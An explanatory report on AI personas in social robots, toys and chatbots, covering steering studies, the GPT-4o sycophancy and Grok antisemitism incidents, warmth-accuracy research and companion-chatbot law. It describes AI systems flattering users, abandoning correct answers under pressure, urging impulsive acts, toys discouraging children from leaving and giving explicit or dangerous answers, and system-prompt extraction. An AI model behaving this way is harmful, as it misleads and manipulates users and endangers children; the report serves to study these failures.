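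GPT-5.5-mini then converts the transcript into a persona specification, a structured form that records the person's traits, values, motives, attitude to risk and sense of identity, along with if-then rules. In the paper's example, the specification for Albert Einstein includes very high openness and a rule to answer muddled scientific questions with a concrete thought experiment. Software inserts the specification into a system prompt, and Ameca then talks in character.

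One program transcribes the user's speech, the language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Another model classifies the reply as one of seven basic emotions. Ameca plays a facial animation for that emotion while its lips follow the words, and a system of priorities keeps a wide smile from disrupting the lip movements. According to the paper, a conscientious persona restrains the robot's gestures. But since the animations come from a fixed library and depend on the conversation, the persona probably affects the face mostly through the wording of the replies.

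Twenty-five adults each spent ten minutes planning something, such as an academic conference, with the humanoid robot Ameca, which had a persona built from an interview with that participant. They also did this with Ameca as a generic, polite assistant, in varying order. The tailored persona copies the user, which is not always what the user needs. Li, Cao and colleagues give the example of a physiotherapy patient who needs a firm coach. If the patient had little self-discipline, a robot with a tailored persona would have little too.

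To check the copy, the researchers gave the language model, disconnected from the robot, the same questionnaires and games that each person had completed.

| Match with the person | Generic assistant | Tailored persona | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Big Five profile | 0.39 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Same choice in social and moral scenarios | 73% | 95% | Yes |
| Average error in money decisions | 1.80 | 0.44 | Yes |
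| Same answer on social attitudes | 80% | 88% | No |
| Same choice in the prisoner's dilemma | 88% | 84% | No |

A correlation of 0.94 is surprisingly high after such a short interview, and someone should try to repeat it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a player chooses between cooperating with a partner and exploiting them, the difference is one person in 25.

People rated the tailored robot higher than the generic one on every measure. On a five-point scale, trust rose from 3.52 to 4.18, human-likeness from 3.28 to 4.05 and personal relevance from 3.08 to 4.41. The reason is less clear. The tailored robot may have seemed more relevant because its prompt contained information from the participant's interview, which the generic robot's prompt lacked. Participants also complained that the generic robot's expressions were exaggerated and didn't suit the conversation, which could have lowered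 its ratings regardless of its personality. Giving some people a robot with a persona built from a stranger's interview would help to separate these explanations.

### A friendly robot and a rude one

*Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens et al., 2025) tested whether a robot's personality affects people's motivation and performance. The study used NICO, a humanoid research robot, and Vicuna, an open-weight model prompted to act as either an agreeable or a disagreeable art teacher. In an online trial, 66 people read a sample chat with one of the two characters. They easily recognised the difference and would have preferred the agreeable character as a teammate.

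In the main study, 63 people aged 18 to 64, most of them students, played a drawing game with NICO. Thirty played with the agreeable version and 33 with the disagreeable one. In each of twelve rounds, the player had 30 seconds to draw an object while the robot commented and tried to guess what it was. The player scored a point if the robot guessed correctly. The researchers also programmed different gestures for each personality. The agreeable robot raised its arms and gave a thumbs-up after a correct guess, while the disagreeable one put its hands to its face and shook its head angrily after a wrong guess.

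| Measure | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreeableness, 1 to 7 | 4.70 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Likeability, 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 2.48 | Yes |
| Perceived safety, 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.14 | Yes |
| Drawings guessed, out of 12 | 6.60 | 6.39 | No |
| Time with the robot | 15 min 31 s | 17 min 9 s | No |

Motivation also did not differ significantly on any of five scales, which included enjoyment, pressure and a feeling of competence. Becker and colleagues suggest that people may have dismissed the snide remarks as a robot's sense of humour.

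The paper's abstract nevertheless suggests that an agreeable and open robot can improve performance. That claim rests on correlations between people's scores and how agreeable (0.25) or open (0.20) they rated the robot. The scores could easily have influenced the ratings instead, because a robot that keeps recognising your drawings is easier to like. A separate image-recognition network supplied the final guess in each round, so NICO's personality could affect the score only by changing how people drew. The researchers chose the group sizes to detect large effects, however, so they could have missed a small one.

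*Designing Empathetic Companions* (Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) examines trust. Twenty-eight people each had three open-ended, five-minute conversations with Navel, a social robot with a finely animated face, and met a different personality each time. Each of the twelve personalities combined the extremes of two traits. One was "disagreeable and unscrupulous", where "unscrupulous" meant careless, distracted and lazy rather than dishonest. When a user asked this version what it had said, it replied that cats had taken over the space base and that it didn't really care.

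GPT-4 wrote Navel's words from a prompt that listed the personality, the user's emotion and the robot's current emotion. A smaller language model, which the team trained on examples linking traits to behaviour, set the robot's voice volume, gesture size and head movements, and whether it met the user's gaze. These settings depended directly on the traits, unlike Ameca's face.

People noticed all three traits that the study varied. Disagreeableness lowered every kind of trust on the questionnaire, so the robot seemed less capable, ethical, sincere and reliable. Carelessness lowered only the capability rating, and that effect was barely significant (p = 0.043). Extraversion had no effect on trust. People also enjoyed the disagreeable robot less than the agreeable one (2.98 against 3.94 out of 5), but they enjoyed the careless robot about as much as the conscientious one. Their words to the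 disagreeable robot expressed more anger, sadness and disgust, although their faces stayed mostly neutral.

Each of the twelve combinations appeared in only seven conversations, too few to show whether being both disagreeable and careless is worse than being either alone. The statistical test also treated the 84 conversations as independent, although each person took part in three. Trust was measured by questionnaire, and nobody had to rely on Navel for anything.

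People trust a rude robot less, which partly protects them from an openly hostile persona, but a warm persona has the opposite effect. NICO seemed safer when it was agreeable, though its motors and joints were the same. A manufacturer could therefore use personality to make a robot seem safer without improving its safety. A persona specification like Ameca's would also interest a seller, because it records what motivates a person and how sensitive they are to losses.

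### What steering would add

All three robots got their personas from prompts, along with programmed or separately trained software that controlled their bodies. None used activation steering, and no published work appears to have used it to give a social robot a persona yet.

A recent experiment with a text chatbot suggests what steering could offer. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) changed a single activation in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. To choose it, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, such as "Can we meet again soon?", and looked for activations that differed between the two. Raising the chosen activation made a chat character more distant. Three models rated the distance from 1 to 5, and their average rose from 1.1 without steering to 2.8 at one strength and 3.2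 at a slightly higher one. Equally strong changes to randomly chosen activations in the same layer gave averages between 1.2 and 2.0.

Chawla and Dhiman could also reverse the direction between messages, making the character warm in one reply and cool in the next. The three raters judged that 18 to 21 of 24 planned switches went in the intended direction, compared with 7 to 9 for a random activation. Human readers found many pairs of steered and control replies equally distant, so the effect is not always noticeable.

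Steering would allow finer adjustment of a robot's persona than words like "slightly" in a prompt, which PsySET found only partly effective. The persona would also persist without taking up space in the conversation. Users might find it harder to talk the robot out of it, although steered personas were more robust in some of the models that Maiya and colleagues tested than in others.

Steering also had drawbacks. Raters found the steered character's replies less coherent, and at higher steering strengths the replies became vaguer instead of colder. When asked for 9 times 6, the distant character sometimes answered "Who cares about math", which would be unacceptable from a robot tutor.

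Steering a robot's language model would add practical difficulties. Ameca and Navel use OpenAI's models over the internet, so their designers would have to switch to an open-weight model that they run themselves. Adding a steering vector takes almost no time, but conversation leaves little time to check the output. Ameca starts to speak before the model has finished writing, so if steering garbles the end of a sentence, the user will already have heard the beginning.

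A robot's expressions and movements would also have to match its words. If steering makes a reply slightly colder, a program that sorts emotions into seven categories may still give the robot the same smile. *PAMoR* (2026) generates a humanoid's movements from two continuous scales, which measure how pleasant and how energetic the emotion is. A designer could in principle link those scales to the steering strength, so that speech and movement change together.

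### Steering a robot's movements

Researchers have already steered robots' movements by adjusting activations inside vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), strengthening components linked to words such as "slow" and "up" changed how a robot moved, in simulation and on a real arm. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the output changes smoothly with this kind of steering. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes adjusting the steering strength continuously as the robot acts, so that steering doesn't disrupt the task.

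Steering worked less well in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which tried to direct a robot towards red or yellow packets of chips with vectors for each colour. Over ten runs per condition, the effects overlapped with those of random vectors, and telling the robot which colour to approach worked more clearly. These experiments control speed, height or direction rather than character, although slow or hesitant movement could become part of a timid persona.

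### Traits that choose actions

A more immediate risk comes from robots whose language model chooses actions as well as words, as in the system by Tang and colleagues. They describe how an agreeable robot might make tea for someone who is upset, while a disagreeable one might put its own tasks before the user's needs and a careless one might forget tasks. Forgetfulness could be charming in a robot pet but dangerous in a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. Navel's software records which actions produced which emotions in the user, and Nardelli and colleagues note that a disagreeable agent may come to favour actions that provoke anger, though the actions in their study were all conversational.

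None of these studies measured physical harm, so this risk is still a prediction. It is a reasonable one because personality settings have unexpectedly changed what chatbots refuse to do. One precaution is to limit what the persona can control. In *EmoPose* (2026), a model chooses the meaning and order of a humanoid's gestures, but fixed software selects and performs the movements from a library of 29. A hostile persona could lead such a robot to choose an unsuitable gesture, but not to invent a dangerous one. Li, Cao and colleagues likewise kept Ameca's hardware safety limits in place under every persona.

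### AI toys

Toys are already bringing chatbots with personas into homes. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media for families, nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying AI toys. Some of these toys are small robots, such as Miko, which its maker advertises as "Built to be your new best friend", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

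The consumer group PIRG publishes an annual toy safety report, and in 2025 and 2026 it also tested AI toys. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, by Murray, Cross and colleagues, it tested four AI toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. All four called themselves the user's friend, buddy or companion (quoted by Joanne Jacobs), and two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving (extract in FlowingData, 2025).

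Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Two of them, a stuffed panda and a plastic bunny sold for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. The toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, which makes it riskier for a toy to prolong conversations by discouraging children from leaving.

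PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, said that the models behind these toys "are designed for adult users, not children", so the toy company has to add a child-friendly character. If it uses a system prompt, the character may be as easy to dislodge as other prompted personas. However, the teddy bear Kumma, which held long conversations about sex in PIRG's 2025 tests, cut off inappropriate conversations a year later, even in longer chats. The maker of the bunny also promised a review after the 2025 tests, but its toy failed again.

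Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered three toys and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children. Researchers produced these conversations while looking for faults, so the figure doesn't show how often a child at play would hear such a response.

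### Attachment

The toy tests recorded what the toys said, but not how this affected children. Common Sense Media expects that a companion that is always available and always agrees could make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. In *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (CapRadio, 2026), the organisation's Robbie Torney says that magical thinking is normal and healthy up to the age of five, but that an AI toy's responses don't represent a real interaction well. Common Sense Media advises against giving AI toys to children of that age. This caution is sensible because parents lose little by waiting, but it isn't based on measured harm.

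Some designs would probably strengthen attachment more than others. Daily Voice reports that online shops list toys that can copy a family member's voice, and a lonely child might find it hard to put down a toy that sounds like an absent parent. The hot-and-cold character made by Chawla and Dhiman is also worrying because people may try harder to please a companion whose warmth comes and goes, although the experiment did not test this.

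Evidence about old or lonely people is even scarcer. Ameca's users were between 21 and 54, Navel's averaged 27, and nobody who played with NICO was over 64. None of the three studies recruited people because they were lonely, and none of the conversations lasted long enough for an attachment to form. A study of attachment would need to leave robots with different personas in people's homes for months and record how much time the users spend with other people. It should also record how users react when the persona changes, because a company can alter or withdraw a persona with a software update.

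## Personality settings in consumer chatbots and the law

A company can change a chatbot's or a robot's persona for every user at once with a software update. ChatGPT users can also adjust the chatbot's persona themselves.

### What ChatGPT users can adjust

ChatGPT has seven styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI publishes sample answers in each style. The answer to whether ants farm fungi is yes in all seven, and only the tone differs. On questions of judgement, the advice also differs a little. In one example, someone read the user's message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Professional answer is "yes, you're probably overthinking it", while the Efficient answer is that the user can't conclude anything without more data.

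Since 19 December 2025, users have also been able to adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). They can set each to More, Default or Less, and do the same for emoji and for headers and lists. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how warmth changes the answer to a request for job interview tips. With more warmth, the answer opens with "You've got this." With less, the answer uses a neutral tone and recommends researching the company and practising responses. OpenAI intends the cooler answers to be as long and complete as the warmer ones.

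According to OpenAI, choosing a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or "the safety rules it follows", and should not affect emails, code or other documents that ChatGPT writes on request. Saved memories, custom instructions and requests made during a conversation can all weaken or override the personality.

These pages don't explain how the settings work. The best public clue is OpenAI's guide for developers, *Shaping your agent's personality*, which compares ChatGPT's presets to a personality written into a system prompt. That suggests the settings add instructions to the conversation, perhaps with training that helps the model follow them. OpenAI runs its own models, so it could steer their activations, but nothing in its guides indicates that it does so here.

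If the settings are instructions, OpenAI's assurance about safety needs testing, because the model may follow the same rules less reliably under some settings. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues told a small Llama model to be joyful, it refused fewer harmful requests. ChatGPT's models are much larger and may be less affected, but OpenAI's help pages give no measurements for the different settings.

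### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly to make its default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users excessively. A few days later, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

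OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

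Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let personality problems block a launch. It also promised users a choice of several default personalities, so today's settings are partly a response to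 this failure.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The system prompt may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. Instructions clearly had some effect on the flattery, since OpenAI used them to reduce it before it restored the old model.

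### Why user ratings missed the problem

An experiment with a newer model helps explain why a user trial didn't catch the flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas, and also included a version with no persona. The "objective" persona judged claims on their merits and held its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The "soft" flatterer was supportive and disagreed only gently. The "hard" flatterer put agreement above accuracy.

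| Persona | Agrees with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No persona | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard flatterer | 89.5% | 8.7% |

These scores come from standard benchmarks. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions, and had 198 others use one to get feedback on two emails. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and less trustworthy than the version with no persona. Their ratings of the two flattering personas did not differ significantly from their ratings of the version with no persona. The final emails were about equally good with all four versions.

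The participants may seldom have encountered the flattering chatbots' worst errors, because opinions about the working week have no correct answer for a model to abandon. But a company's trial users are often in the same position, since they can tell whether a reply is pleasant but usually can't tell whether the model would have given up a correct answer under pressure. On this evidence, a company could make its chatbot far less reliable without lowering its ratings.

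### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before the posts had accidentally restored old instructions.

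xAI traced the behaviour to three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. None of the three mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to put being engaging above its core values, and to echo hatred that was already in a thread.

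Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and compared Grok's behaviour under different versions of the instructions to find the lines responsible. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI paused Grok's replies. That day, xAI said it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

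xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Over the preceding holiday weekend, the company had also changed its public instructions for Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. The timing fits xAI's account, since the worst posts came within hours of the accidental update, but the weekend change may have made them more likely. Musk offered yet another description on 9 July, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI has not published the results of its tests, so outsiders can't separate these causes.

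Both companies found the fault only after release. xAI took hours and OpenAI took days, probably because anyone can recognise praise of Hitler, while excessive agreement is hard to spot in a single conversation. OpenAI's update involved new training, but a few ordinary-sounding sentences were enough to change Grok's persona badly.

### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

A warm manner might be harmless if it changed only the wording of a chatbot's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it changes more than that in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a *Nature* study that first circulated in 2025. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, and told it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B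 and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

The original and warm versions answered questions from four tests: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. The original versions had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In an example from an Oxford Internet Institute summary of the study, most models dismiss the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

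The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages are more informative than the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points. They also show that warm models did worst with users who were upset or mistaken, the people most likely to be harmed by a wrong answer.

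Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on whether warmth caused the errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one test. Training had therefore not damaged the models in general. Warm answers were shorter, but after the researchers adjusted for length, errors still rose by 7.0 points.

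The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have got worse too. The researchers also used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm. This tended to reduce accuracy too, but less than training for warmth did, and less consistently. The largest losses were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, both when the user stated a false belief.

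A later study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), disputes the conclusion. The researchers built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained three small models on warm versions of the replies and, separately, on the original replies. Training on the original replies provided a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked.

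| Model and test | Accuracy before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B, misconceptions | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, misconceptions | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, general knowledge | 49% | 35% | 44% |

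Neutral training made the models worse by about as much as warm training did. Shi and colleagues argue that the root cause was the large difference between long, casual conversations and the test questions, not warmth.

Both studies' results can be correct for the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only models of about 8 billion parameters, which probably forget more easily when trained on new material. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on much larger models. The original replies may also have been worse training material than GPT-4o's rewrites, since they came from older versions of ChatGPT. The newer study does establish that training a small model on chat logs can reduce its accuracy, whatever their tone.

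Training models to be warm can still make them less honest. Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. One version was warm throughout, and the other adapted its tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user was wrong and warm for emotional support. The all-warm version mostly kept its accuracy, but its honesty score fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The adapted version was more honest than the all-warm one in every case. An exploratory experiment that rewarded a single model for empathy also lowered its honesty and its recall of facts.

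Results from prompting are more relevant to a setting like ChatGPT's than results from training. Shi and colleagues found that a general instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best score of the eight prompts they tried. Prompts had less predictable effects on Llama 3.1 8B. The general warmth instruction halved its score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent. The mathematics gain may have occurred because the long prompt led to more careful reasoning.

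*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested sycophancy in role-play, using 275 personas and 4,950 prompts about opinions. In nine of thirteen models, more agreeable personas gave more sycophantic answers. However, models were usually less sycophantic with a persona than without one. A cheerful character may therefore flatter users more than a grumpy one but less than the standard assistant.

None of these studies tested ChatGPT's warmth setting, but they give OpenAI good reason to publish accuracy figures at its More, Default and Less levels, particularly for users who are sad or mistaken.

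### The case for letting users choose

What people want from a chatbot varies from person to person and from one time to another. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that users valued an assistant's follow-up questions when exploring a subject but disliked them when they wanted a quick recommendation. Users' personalities did not reliably predict how they behaved in the conversation, so a company would struggle to choose the right manner for them.

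In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 using eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. They talked with it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and managing a difficult team. They could set all the sliders before each conversation and then move one per message. They chose different settings for different tasks, but generally wanted the chatbot to be engaging, helpful and decent. They valued the control and reported more trust in the chatbot.

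More trust is a benefit only if the chatbot is trustworthy, and the participants also came to see the chatbot as more human. For example, someone who turns up a slider for subservience probably wants a chatbot that follows instructions, and may not realise that it could also become more likely to agree with their mistakes.

Removing warmth altogether would be a poor solution. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on simulated conversations in which a user keeps pressing for a particular answer. They gave each model separate scores for sticking to the facts and for acknowledging the user's feelings. The models tended to give in, but became cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. In one example, a user who believes the Earth is flat has just been humiliated by friends. A good reply would say that the Earth is round and sympathize with the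 user about the humiliation.

Giving users a choice of tone is therefore worthwhile, and the option of less warmth seems especially safe, since the cold models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues were about as accurate as the originals or more so. However, users can't see how the tone they choose affects accuracy. They also have no say in changes to the default, and such changes caused the problems with both GPT-4o and Grok.

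### A quiet change to a companion

Suppose a company rewrites its companion app's system prompt without telling anyone. In one case, the companion starts to praise everything the user does and agree with everything they believe. In the other, it starts to belittle the user. The table shows how four sets of rules would apply.

| Rules | More flattering | More cruel | Who must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
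| California, SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed, unless safeguards against self-harm content are missing | The injured person |
| New York, Article 47 | Allowed | Allowed, if the required protocol and notices are in place | The state attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Banned only if it manipulates or exploits people in a seriously harmful way | The same | A national authority |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Banned if it manipulates emotions and harms mental health | Banned if verbal abuse harms dignity or mental health | The regulator |

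California's governor approved SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), in October 2025, and most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users, not only the model's developer. Customer-service and technical-support bots are exempt.

Under SB 243, an operator must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps against sexually explicit material. None of these duties covers the companion's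 personality, so SB 243 allows a companion to be flattering or even cruel unless, for example, it encourages self-harm and the operator has no proper protocol.

A person can sue under SB 243 only if an operator's breach of one of these duties injured them. A user made miserable by months of insults from a chatbot would have no claim under this law if the operator's notices and protocol met its requirements. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year on suicidal ideation, but these reports won't show whether a chatbot's persona changed.

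A July 2025 draft of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and to undergo regular outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law contains neither requirement. The rule on rewards might have covered a companion that alternates between warmth and coldness, like the character made by Chawla and Dhiman, but not one that flatters all the time. SB 300, a bill to amend the law, had passed the Senate and was before an Assembly committee in July 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB300*, 2026). It concerns sexual content for minors and would not affect either version of the test case.

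New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Section 1701 prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts "expressed by a user" (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). At the start of a session and every three hours, the operator must also tell users that they are talking to an AI (Rockland County Business Journal). The attorney general enforces these duties and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

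The attorney general could act on a missing protocol or notice without finding an injured user. But only the user's words trigger New York's protocol, whereas California's also covers what the chatbot produces. A companion that tells its user they are worthless would not trigger New York's protocol unless the user then mentioned suicide or self-harm. Another bill in the New York State Senate would prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors. Its effect on the test case would depend on which features it lists, and it would not protect adults.

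Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. An authority would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would not have to show that the company intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act does not itself entitle users to compensation.

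A companion that becomes more flattering would probably pass this test. The case against the company would be stronger if it had added the flattery to sell expensive upgrades, or if the companion kept agreeing with a user who wanted to stop taking essential medicine. Article 5 is harder to apply to cruelty, because an insult can hurt someone badly without changing their decisions. A second prohibition bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It could protect a child, but it does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. The authority would again have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm.

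Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to start in August 2026. An app that already carries such a notice would comply before and after a change of persona, because the duty is only to disclose that the companion is an AI. The laws in California and New York don't require an operator to announce a new persona either.

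China's proposal comes closest to regulating the persona. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI interaction for comment. They would prohibit harming users' dignity or mental health through verbal violence or emotional manipulation, and setting "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. They would also forbid providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. The cruel companion would clearly be at risk under these rules. The flattering one would be too if the regulator could show that the company wanted to make users dependent on it. The final rules may differ from the draft, and broad terms such as "emotional manipulation" leave much to the regulator's judgement.

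Users can also sue under older laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-4o a sycophantic, human-like manner that fostered psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida alleged that Character.AI had designed its characters to seem like real people, and that this contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defectively designed product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the design of the personas was a defect or whether it caused the boy's death.

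## Detecting and limiting persona changes

Courts and regulators usually act only after a chatbot's persona has harmed someone. A company that runs the model itself can check for persona changes during the conversation by reading the model's activations. Persona vectors can track these changes for one named trait at a time. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a more general measure of how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona towards any other character.

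### A direction for the default assistant

The researchers used a language model to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and oracle, and write five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B then answered 240 questions in every role, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A judge model picked out the answers in which the models played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from those answers for each role. They also averaged the activations from answers given without a role.

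They then looked for the directions in which the roles differed most from one another. The main one was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for all the fully played roles. A model's reading on the axis is calculated like a reading on a persona vector. A higher reading means that the activations are more like the default assistant's and less like those of some other character.

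Steering along the axis changed the persona, so the axis influences the persona as well as describing it. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba, the company that built it, but when steered away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

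Much of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. The main role directions were nearly identical in a version of Gemma without that training. Steering such versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant made them describe supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious purposes less often. The assistant persona probably draws on helpful human characters in the training text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly found that usable persona vectors appear very early in pretraining.

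### Which conversations cause drift

To see when models leave the assistant persona without anyone attacking them, the researchers had other leading models play users in 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to fifteen turns per conversation. Readings stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing tasks but fell well below it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. Requests for a particular literary voice also lowered the readings, while technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept them high.

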